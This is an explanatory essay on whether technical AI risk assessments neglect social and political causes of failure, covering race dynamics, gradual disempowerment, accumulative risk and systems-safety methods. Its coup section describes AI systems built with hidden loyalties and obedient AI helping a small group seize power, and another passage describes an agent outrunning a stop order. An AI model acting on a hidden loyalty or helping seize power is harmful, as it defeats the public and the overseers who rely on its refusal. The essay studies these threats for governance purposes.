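# Do technical AI risk assessments miss social and political causes of failure?

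## What does the charge say, and how can it be tested?

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement about what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. AI companies assess their own models, governments commission broader assessments, and academics assess the dangers of AI in general. Critics from philosophy, social science and safety engineering charge that the experts who do this work examine the technology closely but pay too little attention to the politics, economics and institutions around it.

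Tests on an AI model go a long way towards settling whether it could help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. But if it could, no test on the model can settle whether competition would lead the company that built it to release it anyway, because that depends on rivals, investors, regulators and the people in charge.

Both questions come up in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic sets one of its capability thresholds (levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards) at models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It sets no threshold for competition, but cites competition as the reason it will not bind itself: if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the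 developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic commits in advance to delaying its most capable models in only two situations: when it has clear evidence of a lead over every rival, and when it has strong evidence that its rivals have contained the risk but has not yet matched them. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an earlier, stricter version of the policy committed the company to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. One executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

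Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that some of the companies' own researchers and employees also feared executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI that it had adopted safety requirements which could slow its releases. OpenAI has halted one roll-out over safety concerns, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. So competition does not always override safety concerns, and the critics want assessors to estimate things like how often it does.

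### Failure paths and technical dominance

A failure path is a chain of causes that ends in serious harm. One possible path in the weapons case is that a model gains the ability, the company releases it with weak safeguards, someone gets around them, and the authorities notice too late. A social driver is a political, economic or institutional cause on such a path, such as the rivalry that hurried the release or the weak regulation that allowed it.

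The word "chain" is a simplification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) follows the tradition of systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies whole organisations along with their machines. It stresses that accidents grow out of several contributing factors at once, and can happen when no single component has failed. In one of its cases, the Boeing 737 MAX-8, it says business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. The company told regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was evidence enough, and it did not tell pilots about key differences in the new aircraft. Fatal crashes followed. An investigator who began with the subsystem would be starting partway through this sequence, after the business pressure.

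An assessment can be "technically dominated" in three ways. Engineers and computer scientists may write and review it, its evidence may come from tests on the model or calculations of how often components fail, or the assessors may ask only what the system can do. Anthropic's policy shows some of each. For example, internal subject experts draft the company's risk reports, and the criteria for outside reviewers include independence and expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, but not knowledge of markets or government.

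Technical staff can dominate risk assessment without technical questions dominating it, and the reverse is also possible. A team of engineers can study arms races, and a political scientist can spend a year writing test questions about pathogens. Hiring people from other disciplines may therefore not change which questions get studied.

### Who makes the charge

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the charge in "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*. According to a summary by Lazar's research group, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they argued against "a narrow technical approach to AI safety" and wanted more work that places the risks of AI "in the context of the broader sociotechnical systems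 of which they are part". "Sociotechnical" here means that people, organisations and machines together produce the result. Much of the research behind the term comes from science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another.

Lazar and Nelson wanted to widen AI safety, not abolish it. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford to bring safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Kroll and colleagues are much less conciliatory. They reject questions about risk "from AI" as such because they think these questions draw attention away from how risk arises in particular working systems.

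In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese tell policymakers that "technical assessments alone are insufficient to govern AI". They cite Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, both critics of purely technical safety work, who analyzed two self-driving car crashes. The cars had appropriate safety features, but the human operators used them rarely or hesitantly.

The most developed version of the charge is older and comes from *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of existential risk studies, the academic study of human extinction and comparable catastrophes. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked in the field, she at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and he at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that most of its texts take a handful of hazards (engineered pandemics, advanced AI, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids)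 and treat the hazard as if it were the risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, also examines who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and what new dangers the response may bring.

Cremer and Kemp trace the habit to technological determinism, the belief that technology advances on its own course whatever people decide. If dangerous inventions will arrive regardless, there is little point in studying the forces that produce them. They therefore complain that "attempts to change political or economic drivers of different risks get less attention." They add that scholars should still study hazards.

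Two features of Cremer and Kemp's argument limit how far it applies. First, they say that analytic moral philosophers dominate the highest levels of the field they criticize, so the writers they criticize are mostly not engineers. They find the field's questions too narrow. Second, their evidence consists of examples from prominent books and papers published before companies began to issue risk reports on their models, so the argument needs new evidence before anyone applies it to those reports.

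Short versions of the charge leave out that some of the writers the critics target do discuss one social cause, competition. These writers hold that military and economic rivalry all but guarantees the building of any technology with a strong strategic advantage. They treat that rivalry as a condition nobody can change, which is close to what Anthropic does when it explains why it cannot pause alone.

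### The case for specialising

The best reply to the charge is that technical experts are right to stick to what they know. An engineer who certifies a bridge says what load it will bear. Other people have to judge whether the council will pay for repairs in twenty years, and the engineer's guess would not be worth much.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked out such a division of labour for AI in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They split evaluation into three layers: what the system can do, how people behave when they use it, and how it affects society. For misinformation, an evaluator could measure how often a model states falsehoods, then whether users believe them, and then whether public trust in the media suffers. The company that builds a model knows it best and should take the lead on evaluating capability. Companies that turn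 the model into products are best placed to study its users. Governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed to study effects on society, since they have specialist knowledge and public data, and governments have a duty to protect the public over the long term.

A related worry is that a wider remit would make the work less focused. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana called it absurd to put threats to civilisation under the same heading as the diversity of people in generated pictures. He was objecting to a longer list of harms, whereas the charge here is mostly about missing causes. An assessor can add rivalry between companies to the causes of a biological attack without adding a new harm.

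The division of labour works only if somebody does the other half, and there is some evidence that nobody reliably does. *Regulating AI* (2026), a comparison of US state policymaking with research on how people interact with computers, found the centralisation of power largely absent from legislative committee reports on AI, even though engineers are supposed to leave politics to political bodies like these. Somebody also has to combine the two halves, and Weidinger and colleagues themselves say that capability tests are insufficient without context. The release question adds another difficulty because the company is itself the institution under study. Outsiders cannot easily see its incentives, and insiders have reasons not to dwell on them.

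Even so, the defence changes what counts as a fair test. Leaving politics out of a company report is not a fault if another competent body has assessed it and decision-makers read both assessments.

### Four claims in one

Critics often run together four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: assessors leave social drivers out | A count across many assessments finds these drivers missing, or named without analysis, and no other body fills the gap | Assessors analyse them regularly, or other bodies do so and decision-makers use the results |
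| Weight: assessors include social drivers but rate them too low | Technical experts give them less probability, severity or priority than later events or comparable cases justify | Technical experts rate them as high as events justify, or higher |
| Record: past assessments failed because of social drivers | Documents from before a disaster show that assessors missed a driver, and inquiries show that it mattered | Assessors had named the driver, or a purely technical surprise caused the disaster |
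| Remedy: different participants would do better | Mixed or public panels beat technical panels on questions whose answers later become known | Mixed panels do no better, or the same experts do as well with a better method |

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Anthropic's policy passes a simple coverage test for competition because it contains both the word and reasoning about it, but the company may still give competition too little weight. What an assessment should cover also depends on its scope. The International AI Safety Report, for instance, is an expert review of general-purpose AI, and a reader should not fault it for omitting topics outside that scope.

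Kroll and colleagues argue that in disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people knew of the hazards beforehand and failed to act, for social, political and economic reasons. If so, at least some of the people assessing those hazards did their job, and the failure came afterwards, among those who should have listened to them. These disasters are therefore evidence against the assessments only if assessors should also have judged how their own organisations would respond. Kroll and colleagues think they should, but someone who supports the division of labour would say that this was a task for managers or regulators.

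To fix this, Cremer and Kemp want a more varied field and citizens' assemblies to judge its recommendations. Oduro and Kneese want governments to hire social scientists without also requiring technical training. STS scholars have their own programme, anticipatory governance, which combines foresight with public engagement. Even if all of these remedies are wrong, the critics could still be right that technical assessments miss social and political causes of failure.

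### Too low compared with what?

"Underweights" is a comparison. To say that an assessor rates a social driver too low, one needs some idea of the right rating. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why omission does not settle the matter. Suppose that

P(disaster) = P(model can help) × P(company releases it unsafely, if it can help) × P(someone succeeds with it, given both)

and that the true values are 20%, 30% and 1%. The chance of disaster is then 0.06%. An assessor who ignores the company's behaviour, and quietly assumes that it will never release the model unsafely, arrives at zero. Another assessor ignores it too, but assumes the worst, that release is certain, and arrives at 0.2%, more than three times too high. Both have left out the same social driver. Only one has underestimated the danger.

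To justify the word "systematically", critics must also show that errors run in the same direction across many assessments, and further in that direction for social causes than for technical ones. Weather forecasters can check for this kind of error by collecting all the days on which they gave a 10% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none has happened, and their absence is only weak evidence of how likely they are. If the yearly chance of one were a constant 5%, the probability of ten years without one would still be about 60%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, that probability would be 99%. A decade without a catastrophe therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of less than two, although the estimates differ by a factor of fifty.

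Cremer and Kemp make this point against the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. They write that it is unclear how anyone could evaluate the accuracy of such estimates. The objection is sound, but it also applies to the critics, because without a way to check Ord's figure, they cannot show directly that it gives too little weight to politics.

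The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has a defect. Disasters in older technologies have known outcomes, but investigators judge them with hindsight, and AI may fail differently. Short-range forecasts about AI prove right or wrong within a few years, but skill at making them may not carry over to predicting rare catastrophes. Surveys can compare technical experts with other people on the same question, but disagreement doesn't show which group is wrong. If political scientists put a risk at 10% and engineers put it at 2%, the engineers may be right.

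## How could AI cause disaster through politics, economics and institutions?

In the 2010s, most discussions of AI risk divided the dangers into accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person deliberately uses it to do harm. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division missed a great deal, because both categories draw attention to "the last step in a causal chain", which is either the machine that misbehaved or the person who misused it. They added a third category, structure, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology in turn.

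Structural risk arises without a single accident or wrongdoer behind it. To identify it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a change in one person's behaviour, such as a more careful engineer or a less malicious user, would have prevented the harm. If so, accident or misuse describes it well enough. If the danger would have stayed much the same, the cause lies in the structure. After an avalanche, they say, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as their builders intended, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to cause the war and widen it, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

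AI could change a strategic situation in a similar way. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the other might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the war that followed might not involve any AI weapons.

Social and economic structures also shape technology. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched those brakes off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

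That crash was an accident with structural causes, so the three headings overlap, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out. The word "structural" can also make people seem less responsible than they are. In the debate under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. It is probably more useful for assessors to look for structural causes in every failure path than to treat structural risk as a third category.

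### Competition that wears down caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI. It has only a few parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
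- A team's score is *c − s*, since precautions slow it down. The highest score wins the race.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at *1 − e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

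The larger *µ* is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains *εse/µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε/n*. Gain and cost balance when

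*s = µ / (en)*

or, if *µ* is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution. More teams, more enmity and a smaller role for skill all push safety down. The formula also explains why the race usually stops short of complete recklessness. The more careless everyone is, the less a victory is worth.

Now suppose two teams can see everything, *e* = 1, and the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the follower 1.1. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.7, it scores 0.8, and the follower can overtake by dropping its own safety just below 0.3. It would take that almost 30% chance of success because it gets nothing if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.4, at which point the follower could catch up only by abandoning all precautions and making disaster certain. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*,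 up to a maximum of 1.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity, *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
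| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when neither team knows its own capability or the other's, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team without this knowledge can't tell whether it is behind or has a close rival, so it has less reason to cut corners. In the fourth row, where enmity is low and cutting corners gives a team an advantage, the risk is lower when both teams know both capabilities than when each knows only its own, so openness isn't always the most dangerous condition.

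This finding is a problem for technical assessment because companies can use published capability scores to see how close they are to their rivals, and in the model that knowledge usually raises the danger. This isn't enough reason to stop publishing scores, because the model leaves out the regulators and customers who need them, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

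A large prize for coming first starts a race like this, and the race continues as each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others. Armstrong and colleagues would try to stop it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams, or steering research towards methods that reward corner-cutting less. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to outside enforcement. Legislatures, agencies and courts can impose the same rules on every company in a country if the regulators have enough money and skill, but no authority above competing countries can do the same for them.

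The percentages depend entirely on the chosen inputs, and the model includes no way to measure enmity in a real company. It also assumes that a team knows exactly how much safety it is giving up. The model is more useful for showing whether a given pressure makes teams more or less careful. A leader with a small known lead takes the fewest precautions, while one whose known lead is at least as large as *e* takes every precaution. Anthropic's commitment to delay models when it is clearly ahead follows similar logic.

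### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces the human labour and consent on which institutions depend. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, so they pay wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. This need has always reinforced the explicit control people have through voting and consumer choice, and AI could remove it.

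Companies replace people with AI because it does a task better or more cheaply. As wages shrink, people lose the influence they had as workers. Managers then hand over decisions to AI as well as tasks, since a company that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't.

Culture changes as AI produces more of the stories, news and arguments that people take in. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough and mostly critical notes on the paper, praises its point that ideas harmful to people can survive once machines do the work. Until now, a culture whose beliefs kept its members from productive work would have died out.

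A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers needs its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues cite the example of rentier states, which get their income from oil or other resources and depend little on taxpayers. They add that even dictators have needed soldiers and police who could refuse to fire on a crowd, and that automated security forces could remove that check.

Ordinary cost-cutting is enough to start this process, and the three domains then sustain one another. AI companies with growing profits can lobby for looser rules. People who rely on AI all day come to think it natural to hand over more. When the next ministry automates, fewer people object and fewer officials are left to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting AI's role in certain decisions and strengthening people's ability to steer institutions, but they concede that nobody has a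 concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone would lose power. Human labour may lose its value, but some humans will still own the companies, computers and land. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Humans with money would also decide what culture sells. A small, very rich group would therefore be likely to end up in control, which the paper regards as a serious danger of a different kind.

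The critic finds it even harder to see how the people at the top could lose power. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are honest and obedient, those systems will warn them of what is coming, and a group that small should be able to coordinate. A slow process would also leave time to respond. The critic guesses that universal disempowerment by well-aligned AI (AI that reliably does what it should) is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

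Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that formal ownership can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the money is raised and spent, while medieval kings had a large say. AI systems may likewise serve a ministry or a corporation without serving the person who nominally runs it. Kulveit added that culture shapes what people want, so rich consumers don't necessarily control it. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost power through open conflict. Charles I was executed and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one.

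Owning property gives people little security if the state stops protecting it. One supporter of the paper noted that people who lose their savings can survive if they can still work, but pensioners who lose their pensions may not. In an economy without wages, everyone would be as vulnerable as those pensioners. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that many citizens might become something like full-time activists, because they could only get ahead by persuading the government to pay their group more.

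A co-author also suggested that leaders might fail to coordinate because some would accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, then let their AI act without restriction. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, who need power now to have any later. The critic tried to make the strongest case for the argument and found it more convincing than expected, but still less worrying than power grabs or AI systems that seek power themselves.

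Work from 2026 has reopened the question of institutions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, trusts political remedies, since humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) replies to hopes of this kind with a bargaining model. In it, institutions can protect people only while

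AI's dependence on humans + the cost of conflict to AI > the share of resources that humans need.

As AI depends less on people, the left side shrinks. Economic growth doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that cares nothing for humans has no reason to give them even a small share of a huge economy. But this result concerns AI that doesn't care about people, so it doesn't refute the critic's main point.

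Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the theory is too technical. It argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down, and that the people in their account are mostly passive. Yet new technology has often provoked revolt, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the film and television writers who struck over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects different outcomes in the United States, China and the European Union, because their institutions differ too much for people to lose power through a single global process. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about technological determinism therefore also applies to this theory, even though it was designed to account for society.

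But resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the Luddites was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and expect automated security forces to contain it. Whether they are right depends on who controls those forces and how soon they arrive, and examples from the nineteenth century can't settle that. *Gradual Disempowerment* also lacks detail. One commenter wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence for its empirical claims, and neither the critics' guesses nor the authors' replies provide them.

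Both camps think most people could lose their influence without any AI seeking power. They disagree about whether the last few owners and rulers would lose theirs too.

### A power grab with obedient AI

Those owners and rulers might not wait for a slow process. In a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a country. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse, stall or warn the public. AI that can do their jobs and obeys a few people would remove that safeguard.

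A calculation with invented numbers shows how much replacing people with machines could matter. Suppose a plot needs fifty people to cooperate, and each has a 95% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all fifty comply is about 8%. If machines that always obey replace forty of them, the chance rises to about 60%. Real officers watch each other and tend to change sides together, so the true figures would differ, but each replacement would still leave one fewer person who could refuse.

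Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could openly staff an army or a government with AI that is loyal to them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system during development, so that it appears to serve its users until the attempt to seize power begins. Or a few people inside a company or government could have sole access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. A head of state, a company executive or a group of insiders might try this, and their motives could be ordinary, such as fear of losing office.

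Secrecy and dependence on AI make a seizure of power harder to prevent. The fewer people who know what a system can do, the fewer can object, and an institution that has dismissed its human staff can't easily rehire them in a crisis. The proposed safeguards are therefore meant to be in place early. Developers can train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. Independent inspectors can check systems for hidden loyalties. Companies can avoid giving any one person sole control of their best systems, and governments can give several bodies access to strong AI so that courts and legislatures can still check the executive. Armies can require AI to put the law above any commander's orders.

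The critic of gradual disempowerment thinks that coups would concentrate power more severely than economic change would. But economic change could also make a coup harder to resist. If the economy no longer needed most people's work, they would have little leverage against somebody seizing power, because a general strike would cause little disruption.

### Many smaller harms and one shock

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risk, in which one event such as a sudden takeover brings catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which many lesser harms build up until society can't withstand the next one. As Jedlička summarizes Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI assistants manipulate people, attackers use AI against computer networks and in biology, surveillance spreads, trust declines, the economy becomes less stable, and governments and companies infringe people's rights. Society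 could survive any one of these harms, but together they make one another harder to remedy, because a public that trusts nobody is harder to rally against a cyberattack, and a government short of money is slower to repair the damage.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, connects structural risks with Charles Perrow's older idea of "normal accidents". In a complex and tightly connected system, minor failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even if each part seems to work. In a highly optimised global supply chain, for instance, a small disruption could set off a disproportionately large cascade of failures. Chin also points to indirect effects, such as unemployment from automation that leads to political unrest.

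Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a society can absorb shocks up to size 10, and that the yearly chance of a shock larger than *x* is 1/*x*². The chance of collapse is then 1% a year. Now add five AI harms, each of which lowers the society's capacity by one unit. Any one of them alone would raise the chance of collapse only slightly, to about 1.2%, so an assessor who examined them separately and added up the increases would estimate about 2.2%. But all five together cut the capacity to 5, which raises the chance to 4%. The assessor's total misses more than half of the increase, even though each separate assessment was correct.

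This path can start without any particular decision. Feedback between the weakened institutions sustains it, and it ends with a shock that might have nothing to do with AI. A country has more ways to interrupt it than to interrupt a coup, since it can repair any of the damaged institutions, keep reserves, or loosen the connections between systems so that failures spread less. Jedlička's objection about missing resistance has some force here, because people often respond to visible harms by demanding regulation. The scenario is most plausible where each harm is too small to provoke that response, or where the institutions that would respond have themselves been damaged.

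### Do social causes work only through technical failures?

A defender of technical assessment could accept all four paths and still argue that they change little. On this view, rivalry, greed and weak laws are dangerous only because they lead to the release of an unsafe system, so measuring how unsafe the system is already accounts for their effect. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ordered their extinction scenarios in a way that resembles this reasoning. The first tier consists of events in which a dangerous AI enters use, and the second includes "hazardous social conditions", such as unsafe development races and the economic displacement of humans. But they did not conclude that technical researchers could ignore society, and much of their report deals with AI systems that serve many people with different interests.

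The objection is strongest for the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if *s* is the leader's level of safety, the chance of disaster is *1 − s*, regardless of what lowered *s*. An assessor who could measure *s* on the day of release wouldn't need to know anything about the rival. But assessors often have to judge earlier. A leader with a capability of 1.5 takes every precaution when its closest rival is at 0.5, and its safety drops to 0.4 when the rival reaches 1.1, even though its own capability hasn't changed. An assessment made before the rival advanced would have found no danger, and the rival's progress would have made it out of date.

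Technical risk assessments can miss the danger of a power grab because the AI involved may have no technical fault. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that human misuse "may begin with a system working exactly as intended." An AI that carries out its owner's orders during a coup is obedient, reliable and under control, so it would do well on tests for those qualities. Inspectors might still discover a hidden loyalty, which is a defect from the public's point of view even if the builder wanted it, and testers can estimate how much a model could help plotters. But no test on the model will show whether someone is likely to attempt a coup, or whether the army and the courts would resist.

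Technical tests can catch some sources of accumulative risk, such as a model that manipulates its users or makes cyberattacks easier. They may miss surveillance and job losses, which can come from systems that work well. How these harms combine also depends on the condition of the institutions they affect, which varies by country.

Gradual disempowerment is the disputed case, and much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit argues that disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. The critic is much less worried about AI that meets this standard. Kulveit accepts that alignment would remove the danger if it meant AI carrying out the considered wishes of all humanity. If a defender of the objection adopted this broad meaning and called every bad outcome a technical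 failure, the objection would be true by definition, and an engineer testing a model could not apply it.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a better way to divide the work. They describe the danger as a gap:

*G = C*<sub>AI</sub> *− C*<sub>control</sub>

The first term stands for the important capabilities of AI systems, and the second for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. Neither has an agreed unit, so the formula is only shorthand. Capability tests measure the first term, but tests of technical safeguards cover only part of the second. If a regulator loses half its inspectors, the gap widens even if no model changes.

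## How do technical methods come to leave social causes out?

A risk assessment can leave out social causes, such as a regulator's shortage of inspectors or a company's fear of its rivals, without anybody deciding that they don't matter. Assessors have to choose what to examine, what to measure, how far back to trace a cause and how to combine the safeguards in their analysis. These choices can exclude social causes even though each usually has a defensible technical reason. Assessors' employers and funders may narrow the questions further.

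Researchers can leave social causes out for innocent reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail under the same conditions. Early on, it sets aside the "sociotechnical nature of safety" in order "to keep the analysis focused", which is reasonable in a single paper. Yet the first shared weakness it lists, that developers may be unwilling or unable to make the sacrifices safety requires, is a social one.

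### Where the system ends

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the first International AI Safety Report. That report's glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, "such as user interfaces or content filters", in an application that people can use. This definition leaves out the users, their employers, the developer's managers and the regulator. The glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe argues that drawing the system's boundary so narrowly hides some ways to make AI safer. A ban, a training requirement or a better working procedure changes nothing inside that boundary, so it doesn't look like a safety measure.

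Dobbe's alternative comes from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of systems safety. Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system in the setting where people use it, not of any single component. Reliable components therefore don't guarantee safety. A very accurate facial recognition program, for example, may help its owners persecute a minority more efficiently. A system can also be safe when some of its components are unreliable. Weather models make mistakes, but pilots can still fly safely because they receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

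Leveson's method of hazard analysis, which *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies to algorithms in the public sector, starts from unacceptable losses. Analysts then map who controls whom and what information flows back. They look for actions that could lead to a loss in bad conditions, and work out how each could come about. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a generic AI company that uses AI agents to write its own code. One danger it identifies is that an order to stop an agent could come too late. The person in charge can see the problem and follow the correct procedure, but approval takes longer than the agent needs to do the damage. No part has broken, and a test of the model alone would not reveal the delay.

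Dobbe acknowledges that the International AI Safety Report covers labour markets and market concentration, names competitive pressure as a reason why companies neglect risk management, and recommends systems safety, though not in its executive summary. Dobbe objects that these points have little effect on the report's definitions or its mostly technical remedies. Dobbe also concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can judge safety without a context of use. This goes too far, because having too many uses to check leaves a system's safety unproven but doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

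An analysis with a wide boundary has no obvious place to stop. Leveson's list of relevant factors includes political processes, managers' attitudes, the law's effect on accident investigations, and public sentiment. Claims about social causes can also be harder to disprove than technical claims. A test next week could disprove the claim that a filter blocks 99 out of 100 requests of a certain kind, but ten years without an accident might not disprove the claim that a company has an unsafe culture, and after an accident it would be easy to find supporting evidence. Carlucci and colleagues stopped at the edge of the company because they feared that including society's losses would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". They add that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different map and found different hazards.

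Assessors can avoid much of this omission by stating social causes as claims that could be shown to be false. For example, an auditor could check whether the safety team can stop a release without the chief executive's consent, which is a claim about power inside a company. The claim that commercial pressure is excessive is harder to check until someone specifies what that pressure would lead people to do, and by when.

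### What gets a number

Engineers usually describe a risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, credit the methods built on these three questions with making many systems safer. But they argue that the push for numbers has led analysts to treat whatever is hard to measure as less relevant. They would also ask who bears the harm, whether it builds up over time, whether the people exposed had any say, and whether analysts know what kinds of harm to expect.

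An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes how the American and British government institutes for AI testing jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The institutes relied mainly on industry benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. These scored the model's skill at hacking, software engineering and tasks relevant to chemical and biological weapons, but the institutes had no similar score for what OpenAI's managers would do if the results were bad.

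In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues think that narrow technical remedies persist partly because numbers like AUC make them easy to evaluate. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a program tells two kinds of case apart, such as harmful and harmless text.

Focusing on what can be measured doesn't always make assessors underestimate a risk. An assessor who ignores a social cause may be assuming the worst about it, as in the earlier calculation about unsafe release. Assessors probably underestimate the risk most often when the missing cause opens a separate route to disaster. For example, an assessor who adds up the risk from each route but leaves out a coup with obedient AI treats such a coup as impossible.

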